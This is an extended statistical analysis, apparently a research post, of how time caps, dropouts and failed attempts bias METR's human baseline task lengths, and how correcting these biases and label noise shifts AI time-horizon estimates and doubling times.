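The share of people who finish is Φ(z), the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. The height of that curve at z is φ(z). The slope of the curve at any point x is −xφ(x), so adding up xφ(x) over everything to the left of z gives −φ(z). Dividing by the share of people who finish turns this total into an average, −φ(z)/Φ(z). Converted back into the logarithm of hours, the expected log time of the successes is:

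ln M − σφ(z)/Φ(z)

The recorded length is therefore about M × e^(−σφ(z)/Φ(z)), which is always less than M.

If σ is 0.78, as METR estimates, and attempts are capped at eight hours, a task with a true median of eight hours has a recorded length of about 4.3 hours. Here z is zero, so φ(0)/Φ(0) is 0.399/0.5, or 0.798. Multiplying by 0.78 gives 0.622. Since e^(−0.622) is 0.537, the recorded length is 0.537 × 8 hours.

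| True median | Share who finish | Recorded length | Chance that at least one of four people finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours | nearly 100% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours | 94% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours | 56% |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours | 14% |

The longest task in the table takes 16 times as long as the shortest, but its recorded length is only about three times the shortest task's. Beyond eight hours, doubling the true median adds less than an hour to the recorded length. The recorded lengths of the 16-hour and 32-hour tasks are so close that one could not distinguish the two tasks from a handful of successful attempts.

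The last column matters because a typical METR task gets about four attempts. A 32-hour task would usually have no successes, so a researcher would estimate its length. But about one time in seven, someone would finish within the cap, and METR's rule would replace the estimate with a time of around six hours.

METR believes that several of its tasks truly take eight hours or more. If a baseliner finished one of them under the cap, its label would probably fall between four and eight hours, so labels in that range are the most likely to be too short because of the cap. The longest labels are mostly researchers' estimates, which this calculation doesn't cover.

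Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would not solve the problem, because both leave out the unsuccessful attempts. METR says the change would raise its task lengths by about 25%. On the eight-hour task, the average of the successful times would be about 4.7 hours instead of 4.3.

The compression can be even worse if times are not log-normal. Without a cap, abstractapplic's two tasks, which take 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 hours, would have geometric means of about 4.8 and 38.5 hours, so the cap hides an eightfold difference. The example assumes that both tasks have at least one success, but with four baseliners, the longer task would have one only about a quarter of the time.

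Time limits can hide differences in other software experiments too. In *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022), two groups worked on tasks with Docker Compose, a tool for running several linked programs together. On two of the tasks, most of the experimental group finished, but only about half of the control group did. Nobody submitted a wrong solution, so all the failures came from the time limit. The researchers kept the unfinished attempts and counted their times up to the limit, but thought the difference between the groups might have been larger without the limit.

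### How much people's times vary

METR calculated σ from successful attempts, so the cap may already have made its estimate too small. For a task with a true median of eight hours and a true σ of 0.78, the log times of the people who finish have a standard deviation of only 0.47. For a task with a median of two hours and the same σ, the standard deviation would be 0.72, because the cap removes few people.

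If σ is really 1, the recorded lengths of the four tasks in the table would be about 1.7, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.1 hours. The eight-hour task would be recorded at less than half its true length. A larger share of people would finish the two longest tasks, because a wider spread includes more very fast people, but their times would be even less typical.

METR found no clear change in the scatter as tasks got longer, although the cap should make successful times agree more closely on long tasks. People's true times may vary more on long tasks, with the cap hiding the increase, in which case the bias would be larger. The cap may also have removed fewer slow attempts than the calculation assumes, which would make the bias smaller. Or METR may have had too few long tasks with several successes to detect a change.

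Usability tests, in which researchers time people using software, suggest that the calculated bias is about the right size. Rummel (2017), in *Beyond Average*, analysed 144 tasks from 16 tests of business software at the company SAP. Each test had between 8 and 18 participants, and three-quarters of them succeeded on the median task. Rummel used a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts, to estimate when half of all participants would have finished.

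Among tasks that more than 60% of people completed, the geometric mean of the successful times was roughly the estimated median multiplied by the completion rate. For example, if 75% of people succeeded, their geometric mean time was about 75% of the estimated median. The log-normal formula with METR's σ gives 72% for that completion rate and 61% for a completion rate of 60%.

This agreement is only partial support, because Rummel also had to assume, without observing it, that each person who failed would have needed at least as long as the slowest person who succeeded. His simple rule also became less reliable when he included tasks with lower completion rates, which many of METR's longest tasks have.

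### People who would not finish with more time

The log-normal calculation assumes that everyone would eventually solve the task. *PLIERS* (2019), which describes a process for designing programming languages, gives a reason to doubt this. In its programming studies, the researchers could usually set time limits long enough that they believed anyone still working at the end would not have finished even with substantially more time. Some participants seemed to lack programming skill, while others had chosen a design that made the problem much harder.

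When some baseliners fail because they lack the skill, the cap can seem to shorten the recorded length more than it does. Suppose that a fifth of baseliners could never solve a task and that the others have a median time of four hours. With σ at 0.78, about 81% of the capable people finish within eight hours, which is 65% of everyone. The recorded length is 3.1 hours, the same as if the other fifth had never taken part. That is still too short for the capable group, but someone who assumed that everyone who failed needed more time would overestimate how much the cap had shortened the recorded length.

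A poor choice of design is different, because a capable person can make one. In a hypothetical example, half the baseliners pick a good approach and need four hours, and the other half pick a bad one and would need 16. The geometric mean for everyone is eight hours, but only the first group finishes under the cap, so the recorded length is four hours. Kwa and colleagues note that this bias is especially important when a task involves some guessing, because AI models have to guess too. The recorded length would then describe people who guessed well, while the model's success rate would include its bad guesses.

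### When people leave by choice

Most people who give up do so before the cap, and the effect on task length depends on who they are. The same formula can describe many of these cases with one more quantity, ρ, the correlation between a person's inclination to leave and the logarithm of the time they would need. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when slower people are more likely to leave. If the two follow bell curves together, the expected log time of the people who stay and finish is:

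ln M − ρσφ(z)/Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who stay. The table applies the formula to a task with a true median of eight hours, no time cap and a σ of 0.78. Half of the people leave in every row, and only the reason for leaving changes.

| Who leaves | ρ | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0 | 8.0 hours |
| People who expect to take long, judging roughly | 0.5 | 5.9 hours |
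| The less skilled half | 0.71 | 5.2 hours |
| Everyone who would need more than eight hours | 1 | 4.3 hours |
| The more skilled half | −0.71 | 12.4 hours |

Leaving at random doesn't shorten the recorded length in the first row because everyone is equally likely to leave. But interruptions at a constant hourly rate remove more of the slow attempts. At about 8% an hour, half of the attempts would finish and the recorded length would be about 5.6 hours, almost as short as when the less skilled half leaves.

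The bias can be largest when people quit because they expect a task to take a long time. If they predicted perfectly and quit whenever a task would take them more than eight hours in total, the result would be the same as under an eight-hour cap, even if they all quit after the first hour. No other way of losing half of the people gives a shorter expected length, because only the fastest half remains.

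Better-paid work elsewhere could lead people to leave sooner. If everyone who needed more than five hours knew this in advance and left, only 27% would finish the eight-hour task, and its recorded length would be 3.1 hours. Real forecasts are less accurate. If the correlation between forecast and actual times were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the bias on the logarithmic scale would be about half as large as with perfect foresight.

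The row for less skilled people assumes skill accounts for half of the variance in log times and luck for the rest. Some less skilled people would have been lucky and finished quickly, so losing this group shortens the recorded length less than losing everyone who would have been slow. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post that compares AI models with METR's baseliners, argues that this kind of selection affects METR's data. Its author expects the lower-performing baseliners would have taken longer if they had finished, so the task lengths describe METR's top baseliners rather than its average ones.

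Whether this counts as an error depends on whose time METR wants to measure. A length of 5.2 hours may be about right for strong engineers but too short for the whole pool of qualified people. According to the post, different engineers also seem to have succeeded at different tasks. If so, the lengths don't all describe the same group of strong engineers, and some of the differences in length between tasks may come from differences between the people who finished them.

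### When the bias is small or reversed

A high completion rate keeps the bias small, whatever the reason people leave. The bias is largest when everyone who failed was slower than everyone who succeeded. Even then, with σ at 0.78, the recorded length is on average at most about 8% too short if 95% of people finish and 14% if 90% do. The limit rises to 46% if half finish, and higher still if fewer do. Most short tasks have high completion rates, so the bias matters little for them, even if people abandon them for reasons closely related to speed.

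When many people fail, the bias is small only if their reasons for failing have little to do with how long they would have needed. A fault that stops a random third of attempts from starting would reduce the number of successes but wouldn't change their expected average time. Neither would a shortage of people on a particular day, if the people available were as fast as usual. Having fewer successes makes the estimate of task length less precise, but doesn't by itself make it too short.

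The bias reverses if fast people are the ones who leave, as METR's speed bonuses on short tasks might encourage them to do. In the last row of the table, which has no time cap, the more skilled half leaves and an eight-hour task is recorded at 12.4 hours. An eight-hour cap would limit every recorded time to at most eight hours, and this downward error could partly cancel the upward error from losing fast people.

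A researcher can't tell the direction of the bias from the completion rate alone. Suppose that half of the people who start a task finish it, and that their geometric mean is 4.3 hours. If the people who left were all slower than those who finished, the true median is about eight hours. If they left at random, it is 4.3 hours, and if they were all faster, it is about 2.3 hours. Kwa and colleagues judged that underestimation was more likely on long tasks, which is reasonable given the cap and the pay. To check that judgment for a particular task, a researcher would need to know when each person stopped, how much progress they had made and how quickly they had worked on other tasks.

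## Can the times of people who gave up be used to correct the estimate?

The times of people who gave up can sometimes be used to correct the estimate. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that combines these censored times with the times of people who finished. Its name comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. In baselining, the event being timed is finishing the task instead of death. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the failures of AI models, which is a different problem from estimating how long people take.

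The correction works well for people whom the time cap stopped and badly for people who left because they saw a long job ahead.

### Putting unfinished attempts into the calculation

Suppose people's completion times follow some curve. Let f(t) be the height of the curve at time t, which measures how common times close to t are, and let S(t) be the share of people who need longer than t. A finished attempt contributes f at the time it took. An unfinished attempt contributes S at the time the person stopped. Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood, which measures how probable the whole data set is under that curve:

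L = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × S(c₁) × S(c₂) × …

The t's are completion times and the c's are censored times. The best estimate of the task length is the one that makes L largest.

For log-normal times with median M and spread σ, the two parts are:

f(t) = φ(z)/(σt) and S(t) = 1 − Φ(z), where z = (ln t − ln M)/σ

If a researcher leaves out all the S terms, the best-fitting M is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR's rule is therefore the same calculation with the unfinished attempts removed.

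### Four attempts worked through

In an invented data set, one baseliner finishes a task in three hours and another in five. Two others stop without submitting anything, one after four hours and one at the eight-hour cap. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(3 × 5), or about 3.9 hours.

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gives the simplest correction, which assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. At each completion, the share still unfinished is multiplied by the fraction of people still working who did not finish at that moment. Four people are working at three hours and one finishes, so the share falls to 3/4. The person who gives up at four hours doesn't lower the curve, but only two people are then still working. One of them finishes at five hours, so the share falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. This is the first time it drops below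 half, so the Kaplan–Meier median is 5 hours.

This answer is crude because there are so few attempts. It would be the same whether the last person had stopped after five and a half hours or after fifty, because the method uses only the fact that she was still working at five hours.

A log-normal fit uses her full eight hours, but it needs a value for σ, which four attempts can't supply. With METR's estimate of 0.78, the calculation can proceed by repeated guessing:

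1. Pretend that both people finished when they stopped. The geometric mean of 3, 4, 5 and 8 is 4.7 hours.
2. If the median is 4.7 hours, people who need more than four hours take 7.9 on average (using the geometric mean), and people who need more than eight take 12.7. Put these in place of 4 and 8. The geometric mean rises to 6.2 hours.
3. With a median of 6.2 hours, the two replacements become 9.0 and 13.7, and the geometric mean becomes 6.6.
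4. Further rounds change little. The replacements settle at 9.3 and 14.0 hours and the median at about 6.7.

The expected log completion time of someone who stopped at time c is ln M + σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), the counterpart of the formula for people who finish under a cap. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) showed that alternating between computing expectations and re-estimating the parameters never lowers the likelihood.

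The unfinished attempts raise the estimate. If the median were 3.9 hours, only 18% of people would need more than eight hours, so the last attempt would be fairly surprising. If the median were 6.7 hours, 41% would. The two completion times fit the longer median less well, but overall the data are about 2.2 times as probable with a median of 6.7 hours as with 3.9.

That is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 16 hours and so includes the uncorrected figure. The corrected estimate is also 5.8 hours if σ is 0.5 but 7.4 hours if σ is 1, and METR has probably underestimated σ.

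### When the reason for leaving matters

All these calculations assume that people who leave at a given moment would have needed, on average, the same additional time as those who continue. This holds for a fixed time cap and for random interruptions. If interruptions end half of the attempts at an eight-hour task, the successful attempts average about 5.6 hours, but with enough attempts a censored fit gives the correct eight hours.

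The assumption fails when people leave because they can see how much work remains. Suppose a large group of baseliners has a median time of eight hours, with σ at 0.78, and everyone who needs more than eight hours knows it. If those people all keep working until the cap, the Kaplan–Meier median is the correct eight hours. If they all leave after one hour, the Kaplan–Meier median is 4.7 hours and the log-normal fit gives 4.5, because both methods treat each exit only as evidence that the task takes more than an hour. METR's rule gives 4.3 hours in both cases, so the correction recovers almost nothing in the second case.

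The four-attempt example shows the same thing. The table varies only how long the person who left after four hours would have needed to finish.

| Time the person who left at four hours would have needed | Estimated median |
|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| More than four hours, with nothing else known | 6.7 hours |
| More than eight hours | 7.5 hours |
| 20 hours | 8.2 hours |

More baselining of the same kind would not show which row is right. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any process in which stopping and finishing times are linked, there is an unlinked process that produces exactly the same observations. A researcher who has only the recorded times therefore can't test for informative censoring, even with thousands of attempts.

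Other information can make it more or less believable that the people who left a task were typical of those who stayed. If they were also slow on the tasks they did finish, they probably weren't typical. A screen recording might show that someone had a nearly working program when she stopped, or that she hadn't yet managed to install the software. Finding no such difference would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the leavers were typical, because people also leave for reasons that neither their times on other tasks nor the recordings would show.

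Censored estimates assume that people who quit had as much work left as those who continued. In METR's data, the people who quit more likely had more work left, because the pay made it sensible to abandon slow attempts. A censored estimate would then still be too low and is best treated as a lower bound. It would not be a lower bound on tasks where the faster people quit.

### METR's case for leaving failures out

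Kwa and colleagues gave a practical reason, too few attempts at each task, which is a good reason not to draw a separate curve for every task. But a censored log-normal fit with a shared σ estimates only one number per task, as the geometric mean does, and it can use a task with one success and one failure. METR had a shared σ by March 2026. In its research note from that month, METR listed accounting for failed baselines among the reasonable changes it did not try, because they would have required rebuilding more of the model than was feasible for the note.

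Their other reason was that many failures had causes irrelevant to AI models, but these causes call for different treatment. If a fire alarm ends a specialist's attempt after six hours, the alarm is irrelevant to an AI model, but the task still takes her more than six hours. Censoring uses only that lower limit and doesn't count the alarm as a sign of difficulty. It works better the less the interruption had to do with the task.

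If someone lacks the expertise for a task, however, treating her time as censored would make the task look too long for the people METR wants to describe. So the argument from irrelevant causes supports removing unqualified people, but it is closer to an argument for keeping the times of qualified people who were interrupted. METR would still have to tell the two groups apart.

METR's researchers don't dispute the direction of the correction. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured lengths. The log-normal fit must give this result, because every S term increases with the median. Kwa listed this choice among several conventions about human times that could shift AI time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He thought it mattered most to apply one convention consistently,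 but a consistent convention still distorts the estimates for long tasks more than for short ones. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts does raise the horizons.

### Wrong answers

Censoring suits wrong answers less well, because it assumes that the person who submitted one would have needed as much additional time as a typical person still working at that point. Someone who submits a guess before giving up is probably much further from a solution. If the scorer rejected a correct program by mistake, the time is complete and belongs in the likelihood as f rather than S.

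Statisticians use competing-risks models when an attempt can end in several ways and each ending prevents the others. Suppose ten people start a task. Four submit wrong answers at two hours, three submit correct ones at four hours, and three submit correct ones at six. If a researcher censors the wrong answers, half of the six people still working finish at four hours and the rest at six. The estimated median is then four hours, and the estimate implies that all ten people would have submitted a correct answer by six hours.

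Alternatively, one can count correct answers as a share of everyone who started. This share, called the cumulative incidence, is 30% at four hours and 60% at six, and it doesn't reach half until six hours. Calculating it requires no assumption about what the four people would have done if the scorer had sent them back to work. *The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Prentice, Kalbfleisch and colleagues, 1978) argues for basing analyses on quantities like this, which can be estimated from the data, and against guessing what the times would be if one kind of ending didn't exist.

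The drawback of cumulative incidence is that it mixes speed with accuracy. If six of the ten people are right, it can never exceed 60%, however fast they work. If only four are right, it never reaches 50%, so there is no median. It measures how often people succeed within a given time, so it is closer to how METR scores AI models, where wrong submissions count as failures, than to a task length, which is meant to measure how long correct work takes.

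### People who would never finish

An ordinary censored fit assumes that everyone would eventually solve the task. Cure models allow for the possibility that some people never would. The name comes from cancer research, where some patients never relapse. Boag (1949), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of the Proportion of Patients Cured by Cancer Therapy*, estimated the share of such patients together with a log-normal curve for the rest.

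Let π be the share of baseliners who would never finish, and let f₀ and S₀ be the density and survival function of completion times for everyone else. A success at time t contributes (1 − π)f₀(t) to the likelihood. An unfinished attempt that ends at time c contributes π + (1 − π)S₀(c), because the person may never finish or may need more time.

Applied to the four attempts, again with σ at 0.78, the model gives these medians for people who can do the task:

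| Share who would never finish | Estimated median for the others |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 hours |
| A quarter | 5.5 hours |
| Half | 4.7 hours |

The attempts are only weak evidence for one row over another. They are 1.1 times as probable if everyone can finish as if a quarter can't, and 1.6 times as probable as if half can't. To separate slow people from stuck ones, a study has to run long enough for completions to stop, so that the curve visibly levels off above zero. An eight-hour cap on a task with a median near eight hours ends the observation while people are still finishing at a steady rate.

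### Using records of who left

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for lost attempts by giving the remaining ones more weight. Suppose ten strong engineers would each need four hours for a task and ten average engineers would each need eight. All the strong engineers finish, but half of the average ones leave. The geometric mean of the fifteen successful times is 5.0 hours. Since an average engineer had a one-in-two chance of staying, each of the five who finished gets a weight of two. The weighted geometric mean is then 5.7 hours, the same as if all twenty engineers had finished.

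In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) developed a version of this weighting in which the weights change as information about each patient comes in. Weights for baseliners could change with their progress in the same way, because someone's progress after two hours helps predict both whether she will leave and how long she needs. METR's recordings of its baseliners' screens could supply this information, but somebody would have to watch them and score progress consistently.

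Weighting needs a record of everything that affects both leaving and speed, so that among people with the same record, leaving is unrelated to the time they would have needed. It also needs some finishers of every kind, because if none of the average engineers had finished, there would be nobody to count twice. For the same reason, weighting can't undo an eight-hour time cap, since people who need twelve hours can't finish. Unlike censoring, it can account for people who declined a task before starting, provided the organisers kept a list of everyone they offered it to.

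### Using something that changes only who stays

Economists have a similar problem with wages, which they observe only for people who choose to work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, modelled the choice and the wage together to correct for this. His method can correct for unrecorded reasons for giving up, if researchers know of something that affects whether people stay but not how fast they work. A bonus for finishing, offered to a random half of baseliners, might qualify.

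An invented example shows how this would work on a task with no time cap. With the ordinary bonus, half of the people stay, and their geometric mean time is 5.9 hours. With the larger one, 80% stay, and the mean is 7.0 hours. The extra people whom the money kept were evidently slower than the rest. The earlier formula for people who leave by choice, which assumes bell curves, puts the expected log time of the finishers at ln M − kφ(z)/Φ(z), with k standing for ρσ. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.798 when half stay and 0.350 when 80% do. So the two groups give two equations:

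ln 5.9 = ln M − 0.798k

ln 7.0 = ln M − 0.350k

Subtracting one from the other gives k = 0.38, and substituting that back gives a median of 8.0 hours for everyone, including those who left.

The calculation assumes that the larger bonus affects only whether people stay. If it also makes them work faster, the second group's mean will be too low, and the estimates of k and the median will be too low as well. METR's existing speed bonus would clearly violate this assumption. When METR raised its rates, some people may have stayed who would otherwise have left, but the tasks and the people may also have changed over the same period, so comparing results before and after the increase can't replace randomly assigning the bonuses.

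The method also needs a lot of data. With σ at 0.78, distinguishing 5.9 hours from 7.0 with reasonable confidence would take about 140 finished attempts in each group. The combined 280 is close to METR's total of 286 successful HCAST attempts from 2025. A study could pool attempts across many tasks, but it would have to assume that leaving and slowness are correlated to the same degree on all of them. Without a random bonus or something like it, Heckman's method can still produce an answer, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distributions are bell curves.

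### Comparing people across tasks

Educational testers have long had to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answered it. Van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, gave each test-taker a speed and an ability and each question its own time demand and difficulty. The part about time is simple:

log time = task's time demand − person's speed + random variation

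This would help when strong people take the hard tasks. In the earlier example, an average engineer did only the easy task, in two hours, and a strong engineer did only the hard task, in six, so the hard task appeared to take three times as long. If both also do a third task, and the strong engineer finishes it in half the time, the model's estimates would be twelve hours for the average engineer on the hard task and one hour for the strong engineer on the easy task. The hard task then correctly appears to take six times as long as the easy one.

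A joint model requires data in which each attempt is linked to a person and the same people attempt several tasks, with enough overlap to connect all the tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks, and asked METR for it. The model also assumes that someone who is fast on one task will tend to be fast on others. A network specialist may be quick at configuring servers but slow at writing code for a graphics processor, so a realistic version would need separate speeds for different fields, and more attempts per person to estimate them.

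Someone who is usually fast may still leave a task because she started badly and saw that this attempt would be slow for her. A joint model can include her unfinished time as censored, but it then depends on the same assumption about leavers as before, applied among people of equal speed. This version is easier to believe, but it would still fail if people leave mainly because of how the current attempt is going.

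### Assuming as little as possible

A researcher who trusts none of these models can still work out the range of estimates that the data allow. Peterson (1976) derived the limits of such ranges in *Bounds for a Joint Distribution Function with Fixed Sub-distribution Functions*. One limit is the estimate if everyone who left would have finished a moment later, and the other is the estimate if none of them would ever have finished.

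For the four people in the example, the share who would finish within eight hours is between a half and three-quarters, depending on whether the person who left after four hours would have finished by then. Their geometric mean time has no upper limit, but it must be more than 4.7 hours, the value if both leavers had finished when they stopped. This lower bound is already longer than the time METR's rule would record, and it assumes only that neither leaver had finished.

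The bounds are less useful when people leave early. If the person who left after four hours had left after six minutes, the lower limit on the geometric mean would be 1.9 hours, well below the 3.9 hours from the successes. When fewer than half of the people finish, as often happens on METR's longer tasks, the median has no upper limit either. The bounds also describe only the four people who took part, who could by chance be much faster or slower than the typical engineer.

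If people who leave have, on average, at least as much work left as people who carry on, the Kaplan–Meier median becomes the lower end of the range, apart from sampling error. In the example, that is five hours. Many researchers who doubt the log-normal curve could accept this modest assumption, since it fits the incentives that METR's pay created.

### When nobody finishes

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no usable human times. If everyone who tries a task fails, the likelihood contains only S terms, the probabilities that the task takes longer than each person spent on it. These probabilities keep growing as the median rises, so the best-fitting task length is infinite. The Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100%, so it has no median either.

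Such attempts can still rule out short lengths. Suppose four people work until the eight-hour cap and none finishes. If the median were four hours, with σ at 0.78, all four would fail to finish about once in 800 tries. The same result would occur 44% of the time with a median of 16 hours, 86% with 32 hours and almost always with 100. At the usual 95% level, the four failures exclude medians below about 7.6 hours but provide very little information about longer ones.

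A more precise estimate requires information from outside the attempts. Suppose an expert who doesn't know about the failures estimates the task at 20 hours. Combining that with the four failures, and using the error METR measured in its estimates, raises the central estimate to nearly 40 hours, because the failures make the shorter lengths within the expert's wide margin of error implausible. The figure would be lower after accounting for very long tasks being rarer in METR's collection than medium ones. It would also be lower if the expert had already taken the failures into account, because the calculation would then count them twice.

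If all forty people could have solved the task eventually, forty failures at the cap would be more informative, since on the same assumptions they would exclude medians below about 25 hours. But we would also expect forty failures if the task were beyond everyone who tried it, or if its scorer rejected every correct answer.

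## What happens to AI time horizons when failed attempts are counted?

Counting failed attempts raises task lengths, and AI time horizons rise with them. The effect on the measured speed of progress depends on which tasks' lengths change most. Suppose a company releases four models, one every four months, with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. If every task takes people 50% longer than its label, the true horizons are 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours, which still double every four months.

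Time horizons seem to grow more slowly than they do if recorded lengths are too short by a larger proportion for long tasks than for short ones. When baseliners have an eight-hour cap, a two-hour task has a recorded length of about 1.9 hours and a 16-hour task about 5.2. If all recorded lengths came from successful attempts under this cap, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours would seem to have a horizon of about five hours. The three doublings from two to 16 hours would then look like about one and a half, and a doubling time of four months would look like about eight.

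### How estimates limit the distortion

METR's real collection has less of this distortion, because the cap can shorten a label only when somebody finishes the task. Tasks that nobody finishes are labeled with estimates, which can exceed eight hours. The table shows the labels that would result if four people attempted each task, all of them worked until they finished or reached the cap, and the estimates were right on average. Its last column is the geometric mean over all tasks, whether or not anyone finished them.

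| True length | Label if someone finishes | Average label, including estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 32 hours | 5.9 hours | 25 hours |

The three doublings from 2 to 16 hours now appear as about 2.2, and the four from 2 to 32 hours as about 3.7. The scale is uneven, because the two doublings from 2 to 8 hours appear as 1.3, while the single doubling from 16 to 32 hours appears as 1.6. If AI horizons doubled at a steady rate, they would therefore seem to grow slowly at first and then speed up.

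The mixture also adds random error. Two tasks that both take 16 hours could be labeled 5 and 16 hours just because one person happened to finish the first task.

RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length, so lost attempts affect only their pass marks. If weaker baseliners leave early, the average score of those who stay rises, and the pass mark rises with it. AI models then pass less often, and their time horizons come out shorter.

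These few tasks strongly affect the time horizons of the strongest models. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then its highest-scoring model, without the publicly available tasks. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced nearly all of the drop to RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, whereas the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most half of its runs. Much of the 12-hour figure therefore depends on five tasks for which the time limit is used as the human time.

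### A reanalysis that counts the failures

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis of METR's data on LessWrong that treats task lengths as uncertain instead of exact. It carries the uncertainty from failures, small numbers of attempts and rough estimates through to each model's horizon and the doubling time. ErnestScribbler developed the analysis with an AI system, which wrote almost all the code, and published the code with documentation.

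Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. That increase would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of about 15 to 18 hours.

A rough calculation suggests that a 47% increase is reasonable. If everyone who failed an HCAST task had worked until a time cap, the earlier log-normal formula, with σ at 0.78 and a completion rate of 62%, would give an increase of about 61%. The real correction should be smaller, because failures don't affect the fixed RE-Bench lengths and because someone who leaves after an hour shows only that the task takes more than an hour. But if people left early because they saw that a lot of work remained, survival methods recover only part of the missing time, and the true increase could be larger than 47%.

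Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, partly because the trend spans so many doublings. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Opus 4.6's of 12 hours are about 14 doublings apart. Raising Opus 4.6's horizon by 47% and leaving GPT-2's unchanged would add just over half a doubling, a change of about 4%.

Confidence intervals on the horizons became 14% wider. If the new uncertainty is independent of the old, the squares of their interval widths add, so uncertain human times alone would produce an interval about 55% as wide as METR's (1² + 0.55² ≈ 1.14²). That is substantial, but it adds little to the total because METR's intervals are already wide. According to Cotra, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

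Both of those results involve errors that differ from task to task and partly cancel out. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error, in which the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, as the formula for the horizon predicts. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. METR's data might contain such an error if its baseliners were, as a group, much faster or slower than the professionals they represent.

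ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, and warned that this could change the doubling time. Such sorting would make the measured range of task lengths narrower than the true range. In an extreme case, the people timed on the shortest tasks would be 2.3 times slower than typical, and those timed on the longest would be 2.3 times faster. The measured range would then be too narrow by a factor of about 5.3, or 2.4 doublings. METR counted nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, one every seven months. Adding the missing 2.4 would bring the doubling time to under six months.

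The real sorting was probably milder, and it may have been reversed for the shortest tasks. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, while outside contractors timed many of the longer ones. If the staff were faster than the contractors, the time labels on the shortest tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would look shorter than it is.

### Random error pushes the other way

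Random error in the labels has the opposite effect on the strongest models, as METR explains in its March note. These models pass some tasks whose labels are much too long, which makes their fitted curves too flat.

A change in slope can shift the horizon substantially. If a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks and β is 1 per doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is 5.2 hours. If noise flattens the curve so that β is 0.6, the horizon is 9.9 hours, even though the model still passes 80% of two-hour tasks.

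Nobody can remove the noise from the labels, but METR can add more and see what happens. It used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Multiply each task length by a random factor about as large as the error it probably already contains. METR used the spreads it had measured for successful attempts and for estimates, and left the SWAA tasks alone.
2. Recalculate the horizon, and repeat with 200 sets of random factors. Do the same for other amounts of noise. Let λ be the amount, so that λ = 1 adds as much variance as the labels already have.
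3. Fit the curve e^(bλ) to the ratio of the noisy horizon to the published one. The number b measures how quickly noise inflates the horizon.
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, which stands for labels with no noise. The corrected horizon is the published one multiplied by e^(−b).

For Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies each extra dose of noise raised the horizon by about 57% on average, so one extra dose would have taken it from 12 hours to nearly 19. With one extra dose, 95% of simulations fell between no change and a 150% increase.

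METR repeated the correction with other curves, and with only the private tasks:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | Before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| The same, but with success never above 99.5% | about 11 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, with one slope for all AI models | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
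| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

METR concludes that noise could account for 25% to 40% of the time horizon that METR's usual curve gives for Opus 4.6, but warns against relying on these numbers. The extrapolation goes beyond any data, and it assumes that estimates are right on average even for tasks that everyone failed.

The third row gives some support to the correction. When all AI models share one slope, noise in the long labels can't flatten the curve of the strongest model alone. The horizon then starts at about 8.4 hours and hardly changes. METR found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve it tried. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it predicted better than METR's usual curve on 11 of 12 measures. So a horizon of about eight hours for Opus 4.6 seems more believable than 12, at least if the labels are right on average.

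METR also ran a simpler check by lowering every task length above eight hours to exactly eight, which can affect at most 26 of the 228 tasks. This limit applies to the task-length labels and is separate from the limit on baseliners' working time. The time horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and those of older models fell by less.

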